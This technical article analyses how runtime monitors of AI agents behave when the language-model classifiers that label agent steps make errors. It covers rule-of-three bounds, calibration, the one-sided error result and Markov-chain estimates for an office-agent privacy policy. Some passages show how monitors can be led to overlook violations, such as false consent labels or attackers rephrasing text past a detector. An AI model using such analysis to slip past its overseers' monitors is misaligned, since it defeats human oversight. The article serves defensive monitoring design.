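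Language models can be more consistent annotators than people. Given the same definition of non-violent crime, three models disagreed on only 8.4% of the HarmBench conversations. But models can agree on a wrong answer, especially if the definition leads them to it. Labels based on the first version of Berlin and Swanda's harassment definition missed 65% of the harassment in HarmBench. Of the 26 misses, 17 were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians, which the models didn't label as harassment because the definition excluded political criticism of public figures. Revising the definition cut the miss rate to 48%.

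### Sampling from real agent traffic

The sample should come from the agent's own traffic. An operator can collect it before enforcement starts, for instance in AWS's LOG_ONLY mode. Engineers must set aside the test cases before they tune the prompt or threshold, since a classifier tuned on its own test cases will appear more accurate than it is.

They also have to decide in advance how to count missing answers, because a language model may refuse to label dangerous material. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a test of models that screen biological sequences for hazards, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of toxin sequences and 6.6% of benign ones. Counting refusals as hazard warnings instead of leaving them out changed the measured detection rate by an order of magnitude. The sensible convention is to give each refusal the label the deployed system would give it.

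Steps from one run resemble each other, so 1,000 steps from 20 runs carry less information than 1,000 steps from 1,000 runs. Engineers can therefore sample whole runs and calculate the uncertainty from the variation between runs.

### Confidence limits and the rule of three

A test without errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in N independent trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would produce a clean test less than one time in twenty. Solving for it:

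(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/N, which is called the rule of three. For a miss rate, N counts only cases where the atom is true. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 true cases with no misses. If one step in 1,000 is a true case, a random sample would need about 300,000 steps to include that many.

When the test does turn up errors, the Clopper–Pearson limit generalises the rule. It is the rate at which k or fewer errors in N trials would occur only 5% of the time. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, recommend it for tools such as personal-data detectors and give the formula

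u = F⁻¹(1 − α; k + 1, N − k)

where F⁻¹ is the inverse cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution and α is 0.05 for a 95% limit. With k = 0 it gives 1 − 0.05^(1/N), the exact form of the rule of three.

Small tests leave a lot of room for error. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) covers leaks between cooperating agents. Rules and a conventional text-recognition model found only 36.0% of the sensitive values that depend on context, so the researchers added a language model as a judge. It caught 39 of 40 sensitive cases and raised no alarm on 20 harmless ones. At OpenAI, human reviewers checked 100 of about 10,000 decisions by a model that had looked for missing labels in a test set, and agreed with all of them. The limits are:

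| What the test counted | Errors | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's check of its label corrections | 0 of 100 | 0% | 3.0% |
| Misses by the language model judge | 1 of 40 | 2.5% | 11.3% |
| False alarms by the same judge | 0 of 20 | 0% | 13.9% |
| Misses in the earlier confusion matrix | 5 of 50 | 10% | 19.9% |

These limits assume that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the classifier will meet. The judge's 40 sensitive cases were not a random sample, because the researchers chose them to include both values the simpler detectors had caught and values they had missed. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that attackers cannot influence when the detector fails. An attacker who can rephrase a message until the detector misses it breaks that assumption, and a larger sample of ordinary traffic does not fix the problem.

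### What happens when true cases are rare

Suppose that *pd* is true at one step in 1,000, and that the classifier has a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Over 100,000 steps, the expected counts are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *pd* is true (100 steps) | 95 | 5 |
| *pd* is false (99,900 steps) | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags are right, or about 9%. In general, if π is the share of true cases, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

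π(1 − m) / (π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f)

When π is small, this fraction depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Halving the miss rate would hardly change it, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to almost 50%.

Misses are also hard to find when true cases are rare. Suppose a reviewer checks all 1,094 flagged steps and a random 1,000 of the 98,906 unflagged ones, and finds no misses in the unflagged sample. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the unflagged steps, or about 297, could still be misses. Since the classifier caught 95 true cases, its miss rate could be as high as 76%. To lower that limit to 10%, the reviewer would have to check about 28,000 unflagged steps without finding a miss.

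Stratified sampling makes better use of the reviewers' time. The engineers divide the traffic into groups, for example by the classifier's score, label a fixed number of cases from each, and weight each label by the number of cases it represents. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), which uses a classifier to sort security rules written for coding agents, took 60 items from each of three groups. Each label represented about 63 items in one group and 2.4 in another. One overlooked item in the first group counts as about 63 misses, which makes the estimates uncertain. One estimate of the share of true cases found was 67.2%, with a 95% interval from 52.3% to 86.7%.

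Engineers can also plant known cases, such as invented patient files, in test runs. This gives them as many true cases as they want, but it measures the miss rate only on planted files, which may be easier to recognise than real ones.

### Calibration

Many classifiers return a score between 0 and 1, which a threshold turns into a label. The scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of cases scored near 0.8 are true. Engineers check this by grouping labelled cases by score and comparing each group's average score with its share of true cases.

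Uncalibrated scores can be badly overconfident on unfamiliar material. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It assigned about 4,000 of them to some digit with a probability of at least 0.95. A common remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant greater than 1 before converting them to probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme.

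Calibration also depends on how common true cases are. Suppose a score of 0.9 is calibrated on a test set in which half the cases are true, so the odds of a true case at that score are 9 to 1. If only one case in 1,000 is true in real traffic and nothing else differs, the odds at that score are 999 times lower, or 9 to 999, which is a probability of about 0.9%.

### Published error rates

Few published tests follow all of this procedure. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) comes close. It used GPT-4o to label sensitive disclosures in all 2,250 messages that agents wrote during a user study, then compared those labels with human ones. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, independently tested OpenAI's detector on 32 benchmarks. The table lists results from both papers alongside figures from OpenAI, Hsu and Berlin, and Anthropic.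 Where a source gives no false-alarm rate, the last column shows the share of flags that were wrong.

| Classifier | Test set | Miss rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter, OpenAI's test | synthetic text in several languages | 2.0% of words or word parts | 6.0% of flags wrong |
| Privacy Filter, Uppala's test | English financial text | 51.0% of items | 36.2% of flags wrong |
| Privacy Filter, Uppala's test | synthetic medical text | 18.2% of items | 67.6% of flags wrong |
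| Hsu and Berlin's detector | synthetic text for misses, 100,000 real chats for false alarms | 0.1% to 14.6%, depending on category | at most 0.1% per category |
| Anthropic's nuclear classifier | just over 300 synthetic prompts | 5.2% | none observed |
| GPT-4o as labeller | 2,250 real agent messages | 16.2% | 0.16% |

The results for the Privacy Filter differ partly because the tests count errors differently. Uppala requires the detector to mark exactly the right characters, so marking "Dr Ben Morgan" instead of "Ben Morgan" counts as both a miss and a false alarm. A yes-or-no atom does not need exact boundaries, so its miss rate would be lower. The results also depend on the type of text. In the financial documents, the filter recognised formatted account numbers well but missed personal details in prose, such as employers' names. None of these tests measures the error rate on whole files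 read by an agent.

Hsu and Berlin's detector covers 12 kinds of structured identifier, but not names, home addresses or medical histories. The 0.1% limit on false alarms applies to each category separately, so an atom that is true when any of the 12 appears could have a false-alarm rate of up to 1.2%. A language model supplied the reference labels for the real chats. The miss rates come from synthetic text and may be higher or lower in real conversations.

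Anthropic reports that its classifier detected 94.8% of nuclear weapons queries, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were dangerous, which leaves roughly 80 harmless ones. By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.7%. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that, to protect privacy, the company generated the prompts instead of taking them from users' conversations. Anthropic says early deployment data suggest the classifier works well on real conversations, but that is not an error rate. The test also doesn't measure how well the classifier detects queries about biological or chemical weapons.

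*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that its system, which judges a model's answers in the context of the whole conversation to stop dangerous ones, refused 0.05% of production traffic. Every false alarm is a refusal, so the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.05%. The refusal rate does not limit how many dangerous answers the system could have missed. The researchers also had people attack the system for more than 1,700 hours, but attackers search for weak points, so their success rate does not estimate the miss rate on ordinary traffic.

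The GPT-4o result is the most relevant to the office agent because it comes from real agent messages and reports misses (61) and false alarms (3) separately. However, it covers messages that agents wrote in one experiment, not files that they read, and no attacker was trying to fool the labeller. A newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, missed only 4.2% of disclosures in an exploratory test, but 10.4% of its flags were wrong, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o. About one message in six in the study contained a sensitive disclosure. If only one in 1,000 did, and GPT-4o's error rates stayed the same, only about 34% of its flags would be right.

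## How a wrong label changes the verdict

Whether a wrong label changes the monitor's verdict depends on the formula and on where in the run the error occurs. An operator therefore can't tell from the rate of wrong labels alone whether the monitor still gives the right verdict.

### The same error in different places

In the six-step run, the agent reads a customer's file at step 2, the user confirms at step 4, the agent reads a second file at step 5, and it emails an outside address at step 6. The correct verdict at step 6 is "violated". Here is what happens if the labeller makes exactly one mistake:

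| Wrong label | Effect on the stored bit | Verdict at step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| misses *pd* at step 2 | closed instead of open at steps 2 and 3 | violated (correct) |
| misses *pd* at step 5 | closed instead of open at steps 5 and 6 | undecided (wrong) |
| falsely reports *pd* at step 1 | open instead of closed at step 1 | violated (correct) |
| misses *confirm* at step 4 | open instead of closed at step 4 | violated (correct) |
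| falsely reports *confirm* at step 5 | none | violated (correct) |
| falsely reports *confirm* at step 6 | closed instead of open at step 6 | undecided (wrong) |

The miss at step 5 lets the email through. The miss at step 2 does no harm, but only because the agent sent nothing at step 3. The false confirmation at step 5 has no effect because a confirmation at the same step as a reading doesn't count.

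Under this policy, each reading of personal data and each confirmation overwrites the stored bit, so a wrong bit lasts only until the labeller next labels one of these events correctly. Until then, the monitor gives the wrong verdict on anything the agent sends.

Errors can also cancel out. If the labeller misses *pd* at step 5 but falsely reports it at step 6, the verdict is still "violated", which is correct. A correct verdict therefore doesn't prove that the labels were correct.

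### Hazard atoms and permission atoms

For many policies, errors in one direction can cause false alarms but can never hide a violation. To find that direction, rewrite the formula so that "not" stands only directly in front of atoms. "φ implies ψ" becomes "(not φ) or ψ", two successive "nots" cancel, and the following rules move the others inwards:

- not(φ and ψ) becomes (not φ) or (not ψ)
- not(φ or ψ) becomes (not φ) and (not ψ)
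- not(next φ) becomes next(not φ)
- not(always φ) becomes eventually(not φ)
- not(eventually φ) becomes always(not φ)
- not(φ until ψ) becomes always(not ψ) or ((not ψ) until ((not φ) and (not ψ)))

The last rule covers both ways "φ until ψ" can fail: ψ never happens, or φ stops holding before ψ happens. "Once" and "since" have corresponding rules that refer to the past.

The version of the office policy that uses "until" needs only the rule for "implies":

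always((not *pd*) or ((not *send*) and next(((not *send*) until *confirm*) or always(not *send*))))

Here *pd* and *send* always have a "not" in front of them, and *confirm* never does. An atom that appears only with "not" is a hazard atom. A true hazard atom can only make the policy harder to satisfy, so the unsafe-direction error is a miss, which means labeling the atom false when it is true. An atom that appears only without "not" is a permission atom. A true permission atom can only make the policy easier to satisfy, so the unsafe-direction error is labeling it true when it is false.

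An atom's role depends on both its meaning and the formula. If the designer replaced *pd* with an atom *clean*, meaning "this material contains no personal data", then *clean* would be a permission atom. The dangerous mistake would be the same, but it would count as a false alarm instead of a miss. Anyone who reads a classifier's published error rates therefore has to check whether the false alarm rate or the miss rate matters for the policy.

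### The one-sided error result

Suppose every atom in the rewritten formula is either a hazard atom or a permission atom. Suppose also that the labeller makes no unsafe-direction errors, meaning it never misses a hazard atom or marks a permission atom true when it is false. Then if the formula holds on the labelled trace, it also holds on the true trace.

The proof establishes the slightly stronger claim that, for every part φ of the rewritten formula and every step i, if φ holds at step i of the labelled trace, it also holds at step i of the true trace. It works by induction, starting with single atoms and building up to longer formulas.

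- **A permission atom p.** If the labeller marks p true at step i, then p is true there, because the labeller never falsely grants a permission.
- **"not h", for a hazard atom h.** If the labeller marks h false at step i, then h is false there, because the labeller never misses a hazard.
- **"φ and ψ", "φ or ψ".** If both parts hold on the labelled trace, both hold on the true trace. If one part does, the same part holds on the true trace.
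- **"next φ", "always φ", "eventually φ".** Each requires φ at certain steps: the next one, all steps from i onwards, or some step from i onwards. Wherever φ holds on the labelled trace, it holds on the true one.
- **"φ until ψ".** On the labelled trace, ψ holds at some step j, and φ holds at every step from i to j − 1. Both facts carry over to the true trace, so "φ until ψ" holds there with the same j.
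- **"once φ", "φ since ψ".** The same argument works with earlier steps in place of later ones.

The rewriting has removed every "not" in front of a longer formula φ, so the induction doesn't have to cover that case. The case would break the proof, because φ could be false on the labelled trace and true on the real one.

A monitor sees only the start of a run, so the result must be extended to unfinished runs. Suppose that the true run has already violated the policy, but that some continuation of the labelled trace would still satisfy the formula. If we attach this continuation to both traces, with correct labels from there on, the labeller has still made no unsafe-direction error, so by the result the true trace would satisfy the formula too. This is a contradiction, because no continuation can repair a violation. A monitor therefore misses no violations if it reports one whenever no continuation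 of the labelled trace can satisfy the formula, as progression does for the office policy. A "violated" verdict may still be a false alarm, but a similar argument shows that a "satisfied" verdict is reliable.

If the labeller instead never raises a false alarm on a hazard atom and never misses a permission atom, every "violated" verdict is correct, but some violations may go unreported.

In the office agent's policy, if the tool log is right about *send* and *confirm*, a forbidden email can get through only if the classifier misses personal data (*pd*). False alarms, however many, cannot cause this. Real classifiers miss cases even with a cautious threshold, and the result no longer applies to a run with even one miss. The verdict on that run may still be correct, as with the miss at step 2, but the result doesn't guarantee it, and how often it will be wrong is a matter of probability.

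### Atoms with both roles

Some policies use the same atom with and without "not". Let p mean that the file handled at this step contains personal data. Under one such policy, the agent never emails personal data outside, and it puts a file in the encrypted archive only if the file contains personal data.

always((*email* implies not p) and (*archive* implies p))

If the agent emails a patient's record and the labeller misses p, the formula holds on the labelled trace although the agent has broken the policy. The same happens if the agent archives a price list and the labeller falsely reports p. Either kind of labelling error can therefore hide a violation. This problem also arises when two policies share a label, because together they act as a single policy joined by "and".

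Sometimes an atom has a second role only because of how the formula is written. "*confirm* or ((not *confirm*) and *approved*)" contains *confirm* in both roles, but it means the same as "*confirm* or *approved*", where *confirm* is a permission atom. If rewriting the formula can't remove the second role, the designer can give the atom p two labels. The parts of the formula with "not p" use a label that errs only towards "true", and the parts with plain p use one that errs only towards "false". The one-sided result then applies again, because the two labels act as separate atoms with the same true value.

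### Four common patterns

Most agent policies combine a few simple patterns. In each pattern below, X is a hazard atom and Y, where there is one, is a permission atom. A missed X or a false Y can therefore hide a violation, while a false X or a missed Y can cause a false alarm.

| Pattern | Missed X | False X | Missed Y | False Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never X | one X goes unreported | a false violation | – | – |
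| No X until Y | one X goes unreported | a false violation, if Y has not happened | permitted X's look forbidden until the labeller sees a Y | every later X goes through |
| X only if Y happened before | as above | as above | as above | as above |
| Every X eventually followed by Y | a duty to do Y goes unrecorded | a duty that does not exist, until the next Y | the duty stays open until the next Y | all open duties look fulfilled |

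"Never X" needs no memory. If the labeller misses one forbidden transfer, the monitor can still catch the next one.

The second and third patterns are the same policy, provided that "until" allows Y never to happen. One refers to later events and the other to earlier ones, but both forbid exactly the X's that come before the first Y. In both, the monitor has to record whether Y has happened, and that record becomes wrong if the classifier reports Y when Y hasn't happened.

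Suppose an agent may not send anything outside until the user consents. At step 3 the user writes, "I'll agree once legal has looked at it", and a language model labels this as consent. The remaining formula becomes True, and the monitor reports "satisfied" and stops enforcing the rule for the rest of the run. Correct labels at later steps can't restore the rule, because the formula no longer depends on them. Missing a real consent does much less damage, because the agent's next email is blocked, the user notices, and the agent can ask again.

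The designer can limit the damage by making permissions expire. In the office policy, each new reading of personal data cancels earlier confirmations, so a false confirmation lasts only until the labeller next recognises such a reading. Under AWS's "since" rule for large trades, a false approval can let through only one unauthorised trade.

A wrong label cannot change the verdict on a policy of the form "every X is eventually followed by Y", such as "every complaint eventually gets an answer". The verdict is always "undecided", because a waiting complaint may still be answered and a later one may never be. *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?* (Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, 2021) describes a finer scale that splits "undecided" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", where "presumably false" means that some duty is still outstanding. Label errors can change the verdict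 on that scale, because a false "answered" label makes all earlier complaints look settled and a missed complaint never shows up as outstanding. If the policy sets a deadline for the answer, the same errors can hide a real violation or cause a false one when the deadline passes.

### Resetting the monitor

A false alarm can also have a lasting effect. In TRAC, the monitoring algorithm of Alamdari and colleagues, a verdict of "violated" is final. If the classifier wrongly reports personal data and the agent then sends a harmless email, the remaining formula becomes False and stays False, so the monitor can't report any later violation.

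Alamdari and colleagues offer a variant with a reset, TRAC_R, partly because labellers make mistakes. Whenever the monitor reaches "violated" or "satisfied", it reports the verdict, restores the original formula and starts again at the next step. A false alarm then produces only one false report, and an auditor can count how often a run breaks the rule, not just whether it did.

The reset also stops the false consent above from carrying over to later steps. After the monitor reports "satisfied" at step 3, the rule applies again from step 4, so an email without new consent counts as a violation.

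Resetting the monitor also discards correct information that it needs. If the user really did consent at step 3, the reset erases the record of that consent, and the agent's next email sets off a false alarm. A policy that required consent once now in effect requires it again after every verdict.

Forgetting earlier steps can also hide violations. In the six-step run, TRAC_R correctly reports "violated" at step 6 and then restores the original formula, which contains no record of the file read at step 5. If the agent sends the same customer's data to a second address at step 7, the monitor reports nothing, although the user still hasn't confirmed. TRAC's soundness theorem doesn't rule this out, because the verdict after a reset covers only the steps since then.

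The experiments of Alamdari and colleagues cannot show this drawback because they compared TRAC_R using language-model labels with TRAC_R using perfect labels. Any violation that the reset hides was therefore missing from the reference answers too.

The office policy has a better remedy. With the "since" version, a monitor can check separately at each step whether the agent is sending while the policy is open, and keep the stored bit even after a violation. It would report the emails at both step 6 and step 7, and a false alarm would affect later steps only while the bit was wrong. This works for any policy of the form "always φ" in which φ refers only to the present and the past.

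### What research on noisy observations shows

Monitors received faulty observations long before anyone used language models as labellers. Data from the Mars Science Laboratory rover, for example, reach the ground out of order, and some messages arrive days late. Kauffman and colleagues study four such faults, in which the channel loses a step, repeats one, swaps two neighbouring steps, or corrupts a step by replacing its set of atoms with another. They call a policy immune to a fault if the fault can never change the monitor's verdict. A single verdict is trustworthy if the monitor reaches it on the faulty trace only when it would also have reached it on the original.

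| Fault | Which verdicts the monitor can trust |
|---|---|
| Lost steps | "satisfied" if extra steps could never break the policy, as with "eventually X"; "violated" if extra steps could never repair it, as with "never X" |
| Repeated steps | all verdicts, if the formula does not use "next" |
| Swapped steps | all verdicts for policies such as "never X", where order is irrelevant; none for "no X until Y" |
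| Corrupted steps | neither "satisfied" nor "violated", for any policy on which more than one verdict is possible |

A rule of the form "no X until Y" is unreliable when steps are missing from the record. If an approval was given but is missing from the record, a permitted action looks forbidden. A violation can also go undetected if the forbidden action itself is missing.

Kauffman and colleagues conclude that many of the most common properties can be monitored over unreliable channels. That is encouraging for logs that lose, repeat or reorder entries, but a classifier that mislabels a step corrupts the entry, and no useful policy is immune to corruption. Kauffman and colleagues also prove that a policy is immune to any number of faults of one type exactly when it is immune to a single one, so assuming that errors are rare does not help.

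This is consistent with the one-sided result because Kauffman and colleagues let corruption turn any set of atoms into any other, while the one-sided result allows only changes that add hazard atoms or remove permission atoms. They suggest that engineers who know more about their channel should define narrower faults, since some policies will survive those.

A limit on the number of errors can help if the designer also changes what the monitor looks for. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, consider a channel that corrupts at most l observations. If the monitor sees an event at least k + l times, the event happened at least k times, and they prove that no weaker test would establish this. If a labeller makes at most one error in a run, two labelled confirmations prove that the user confirmed at least once.

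The same arithmetic is less helpful for hazards. If there are at most l errors and the monitor never detects X, then X happened at most l times. This establishes "never X" only if l is zero. A classifier also has no fixed l, because the number of errors grows with the length of the run. Mislabeling two similar messages in the same way counts as two errors.

Ferguson and colleagues also correct some statements in the 2021 article, such as those about policies that are always true or always false. These corrections don't change the results in the table.

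Monitors can do much better when doubtful observations are marked as such. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) uses a third truth value for facts that delayed or lost messages have left open, so that the monitor's conclusions from the rest are all sound. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) represents each unknown input by a variable and carries it through the calculation. The resulting monitor gives only correct verdicts, as precise as the available information allows. In tests on heartbeat recordings, it returned to precise results after a long gap in the data, whereas earlier methods that tracked only a range of possible values could not recover from even a short gap.

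Applied to the office policy, this method would distinguish the two misses at the start of this section. If the labeller returned "unknown" at step 2, the monitor would still report "violated" at step 6, because reading the second file at step 5 is enough to make the email a violation. If it returned "unknown" at step 5, the monitor would report that the email violates the policy if and only if the second file contains personal data. But this works only if the labeller returns "unknown" when it is unsure. If a classifier confidently labels a patient's history "no personal data", the monitor gets no signal that the label may be wrong.

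## Calculating how often the verdict is wrong

Real classifiers make errors in the unsafe direction, and how often these let a violation through depends on both the classifier and the run. The simplest calculation gives an upper limit with almost no assumptions, but more precise answers require assumptions about how errors relate to each other and how often the agent takes different actions.

### A bound that needs no independence

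By the one-sided error result, a monitor can overlook a violation only in a run with at least one unsafe-direction error. The chance of at least one error is never greater than the sum of the chances of each possible error, a rule known as the union bound. Therefore

P(the run violates the policy and the monitor overlooks it) ≤ Σ P(unsafe-direction error on atom *a* at step *i*)

where the sum covers every atom and every step. This sum is the average number of unsafe-direction errors per run.

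Suppose the office agent reads an average of two messages with personal data per session, and the classifier's miss rate is 5%. The average number of misses is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 per session, so the monitor overlooks a violation in at most 10% of sessions. This limit holds however the misses are distributed across sessions, as long as 5% is the miss rate over all the messages with personal data in the agent's traffic.

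Other atoms add their own terms to the sum. If a language model judged *confirm* from the chat, the unsafe error would be a false confirmation. If each session had 20 messages that were not confirmations, and the model mistook 0.5% of such messages for confirmations, the sum would grow by another 0.1 and the limit would rise to 20%.

A designer who wants a limit of 1 in 10,000 sessions, with *pd* as the only uncertain atom, needs a miss rate of 0.0001 / 2, or 0.005%. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 60,000 true cases with no misses. If there is one miss, it takes about 95,000.

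The bound is often much higher than the true figure because it treats every miss as if it hid a violation. In the office policy, a miss matters only if the agent later sends something outside. If the agent does so after one in ten sensitive messages, the designer can count only those messages, which lowers the bound from 10% to 1%. The designer must then use the miss rate for those messages, which may differ from the overall rate.

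The bound also applies to the error rate across all sessions, rather than among sessions with a violation. If the agent breaks the policy in only 1% of sessions, the monitor could miss every violation and still stay within a 10% limit. This is more likely if an attacker is choosing the messages.

### Independent and coinciding errors

Suppose the agent reads three messages with personal data, the user confirms nothing, and the agent then tries to send an email. One correct label is enough to block the email, so it gets through only if the classifier misses all three messages. If the classifier misses each message with probability 0.05 and the errors are independent, the chance of this is 0.05³ = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000. If the messages are so alike that the classifier misses either all of them or none, the chance is 0.05, which is 400 times higher.

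Other policies are sensitive to a single miss. Under "never send a message that contains personal data", an agent that sends all three messages commits three violations, and each miss hides one of them. The relevant figure is then the chance of at least one miss:

| How the errors relate | All three missed | At least one missed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| Fully coinciding | 5% | 5% |
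| Worst possible case | 5% | 15% |

The worst case for "at least one" is when the classifier never misses two messages in the same run. Assuming independence can therefore greatly underestimate the risk for one policy and overestimate it for another. Classifiers tend to fail repeatedly on similar text, so a designer should not rely on the 1 in 8,000 figure.

False alarms accumulate over a run in the same way. If they are independent and occur on 1% of harmless messages, the chance of at least one in 50 harmless messages is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. In 200 messages it is 86.6%. A false alarm puts the office policy in force when it should not be, and this would happen at least once in most 200-message runs. For it to happen in only 5% of those runs, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.026%.

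Assuming independence over time can also raise the calculated probability of an event without any new evidence. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a cleaning robot that can't see into the kitchen and knows only that there is a 1/3 chance that the dishes need no washing. A program that treats each time step as an independent chance calculates the probability that the dishes were done at some point as 1 − (2/3)ᵗ after t steps. After ten steps this is over 98%, although the robot has learned nothing and the correct probability is still 1/3.

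In another of their experiments, a simulated robot had to dig up gold but was uncertain which squares contained it. When the program treated the labels as independent, the robot usually learned to dig in the same square repeatedly, because each dig raised the calculated chance that it had found gold. Li and colleagues got better results by training a network to estimate progress on the task directly from the whole history. The same mistake is possible when an agent opens one file ten times, because a classifier that always gives the same text the same label has only one chance to catch the personal data.

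### Bounds for combined facts

The sum is a special case of two rules that hold however the facts are related. The chance that two facts are both true is at most the smaller of their individual chances, and the chance that at least one is true is at most the sum of those chances. Solko-Breslin and colleagues apply these limits to an example about leaks, in which an agent redacts a.txt, combines the result with b.txt, and sends the combined file to an outside vendor. The chance is 0.9 that a.txt is sensitive, 0.2 that b.txt is, and 0.1 that the redaction fails.

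The agent leaks sensitive data if a.txt is sensitive and the redaction fails, or if b.txt is sensitive. The first has a probability of at most min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1, so the probability of a leak is at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Assuming independence gives 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. A system that blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more would stop the file if it used the first figure and send it if it used the second. The gap can be much wider, for example when the agent runs the same redaction tool twice. Assuming independence lowers the estimated probability of failure from p to p², but a tool that overlooks something the first time will overlook it again.

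Applying the two rules step by step can give a needlessly high limit when the same fact appears in several places. Calculating the exact worst case requires considering every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore calculate a slightly higher limit by considering facts only in pairs, and they prove that this limit is never below the exact worst case.

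They tested this on recorded shell commands with randomly generated error probabilities, looking for runs with a worst-case risk above 20%, 50% or 80%. Their method found all of them. Simulation that assumed independent errors found between 83.0% and 95.8%, depending on the threshold. When the sensitive files were known to be positively correlated, assuming independence instead flagged too many runs, and at the 20% threshold only 60.6% of those flagged were above the limit. The reference answers were the exact worst-case figures, so the test shows that the calculation works but doesn't show that it predicts real leaks.

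On long runs that combine many files, the limit can reach 100% even if every initial probability is tiny. A limit of 100% is correct but useless. Getting a lower one requires knowing how the errors are related or modeling how the run unfolds.

### A four-state model of the office policy

The summed bound doesn't account for how long the monitor's stored bit stays wrong after an error. To include this, the designer has to track both whether the policy is truly open and whether the monitor has recorded it as open, which gives four states.

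Suppose that each step is one of the following:

- The agent reads personal data, with probability 0.02. The classifier misses it 5% of the time.
- The user confirms by clicking a button, with probability 0.05. The log always records this correctly.
- The agent handles an ordinary message, with probability 0.93. The classifier raises a false alarm 1% of the time.

Suppose also that all errors are independent. The chance of moving to each state then depends only on the current state, so the model is a Markov chain. The table gives the probability of each move in one step and the long-run share of steps spent in each state.

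| From | To closed, recorded closed | To closed, recorded open | To open, recorded open | To open, recorded closed | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, recorded closed | 0.9707 | 0.0093 | 0.0190 | 0.0010 | 63.1% |
| Closed, recorded open | 0.0500 | 0.9300 | 0.0200 | 0 | 8.4% |
| Open, recorded open | 0.0500 | 0 | 0.9500 | 0 | 27.8% |
| Open, recorded closed | 0.0500 | 0 | 0.0283 | 0.9217 | 0.8% |

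For example, the 0.0010 in the first row is the chance that the agent reads personal data and the classifier misses it, which is 0.02 × 0.05.

The long-run shares follow from the fact that they no longer change from one step to the next. Let x be the share for "closed, recorded closed". A confirmation leads to this state from anywhere, and an ordinary message without a false alarm leaves the run there, so

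x = 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.99 × x, which gives x = 0.6305

Let y be the share for "open, recorded closed", the dangerous state. The run enters it from "closed, recorded closed" with probability 0.001 and remains in it with probability 0.9217:

y = 0.001x + 0.9217y, which gives y = 0.0081

The policy is truly open at 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.05), or 28.6%, of steps and closed at the other 71.4%. If the agent is equally likely to send something at any step, the monitor lets through 0.0081 / 0.286, or 2.8%, of forbidden sends and blocks (0.714 − 0.6305) / 0.714, or 11.7%, of allowed sends.

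The share of forbidden sends that pass is lower than the 5% miss rate, because some misses have no effect and others let sends through for only part of the time they are forbidden. In 11.7% of cases, an earlier false alarm has already made the monitor record the policy as open, so missing the personal data changes nothing. In the other cases, the record stays wrong for 12.8 steps on average, until the user confirms or the classifier flags a later message, rightly or wrongly. A truly open period lasts 20 steps on average, so the monitor often starts blocking sends before the period ends. The share of forbidden sends that pass is therefore 0.05 × 0.883 × 12.8 / 20 = 0.028, or 2.8%.

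Although the false alarm rate is only 1%, false alarms do a lot of damage because their effect lasts. After a false alarm, the monitor blocks every allowed send until the user confirms or the agent reads real personal data, which makes the record correct again. This takes 1 / 0.07, or about 14 steps, on average. In practice, a blocked user might confirm immediately and shorten the effect, but the model doesn't include this.

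Changing the assumptions one at a time shows what the results depend on:

| Assumptions | Forbidden sends that pass | Allowed sends blocked |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.8% | 11.7% |
| No false alarms | 3.6% | 0% |
| A more cautious classifier: 1% misses, 5% false alarms | 0.3% | 39.9% |
| Confirmations ten times rarer | 0.5% | 28.1% |
| After one miss, the classifier misses everything until the next confirmation | 3.7% | 11.7% |

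When the user confirms less often, both results change several-fold, even though the classifier's accuracy stays the same. An open period now lasts 200 steps on average and includes about four further readings of personal data, so if the classifier misses one reading, it usually catches a later one. A false alarm lasts longer because the user rarely clears it.

Coinciding misses make little difference here because an open period of 20 steps includes only 0.4 further readings on average. They would matter much more for an agent that reads personal data at every other step.

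### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

The general method comes from research on self-driving cars. In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) asked how likely a car is to satisfy a temporal-logic formula if the classifier that interprets its surroundings makes mistakes. The car's controller treats every label as true, as a monitor does.

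Their method builds a Markov chain from the classifier's confusion matrix. It takes the true surroundings as fixed, for example a pedestrian on the pavement. For each state of the car and each label y that the classifier might return, it looks up the state to which the controller would take the car. It then adds the probability of that label to the probability of that move:

P(s, s′) = Σ C(y, x), summed over the labels y that take the car from s to s′

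Here x is the true class and C(y, x) is the share of cases of class x that the classifier labels y.

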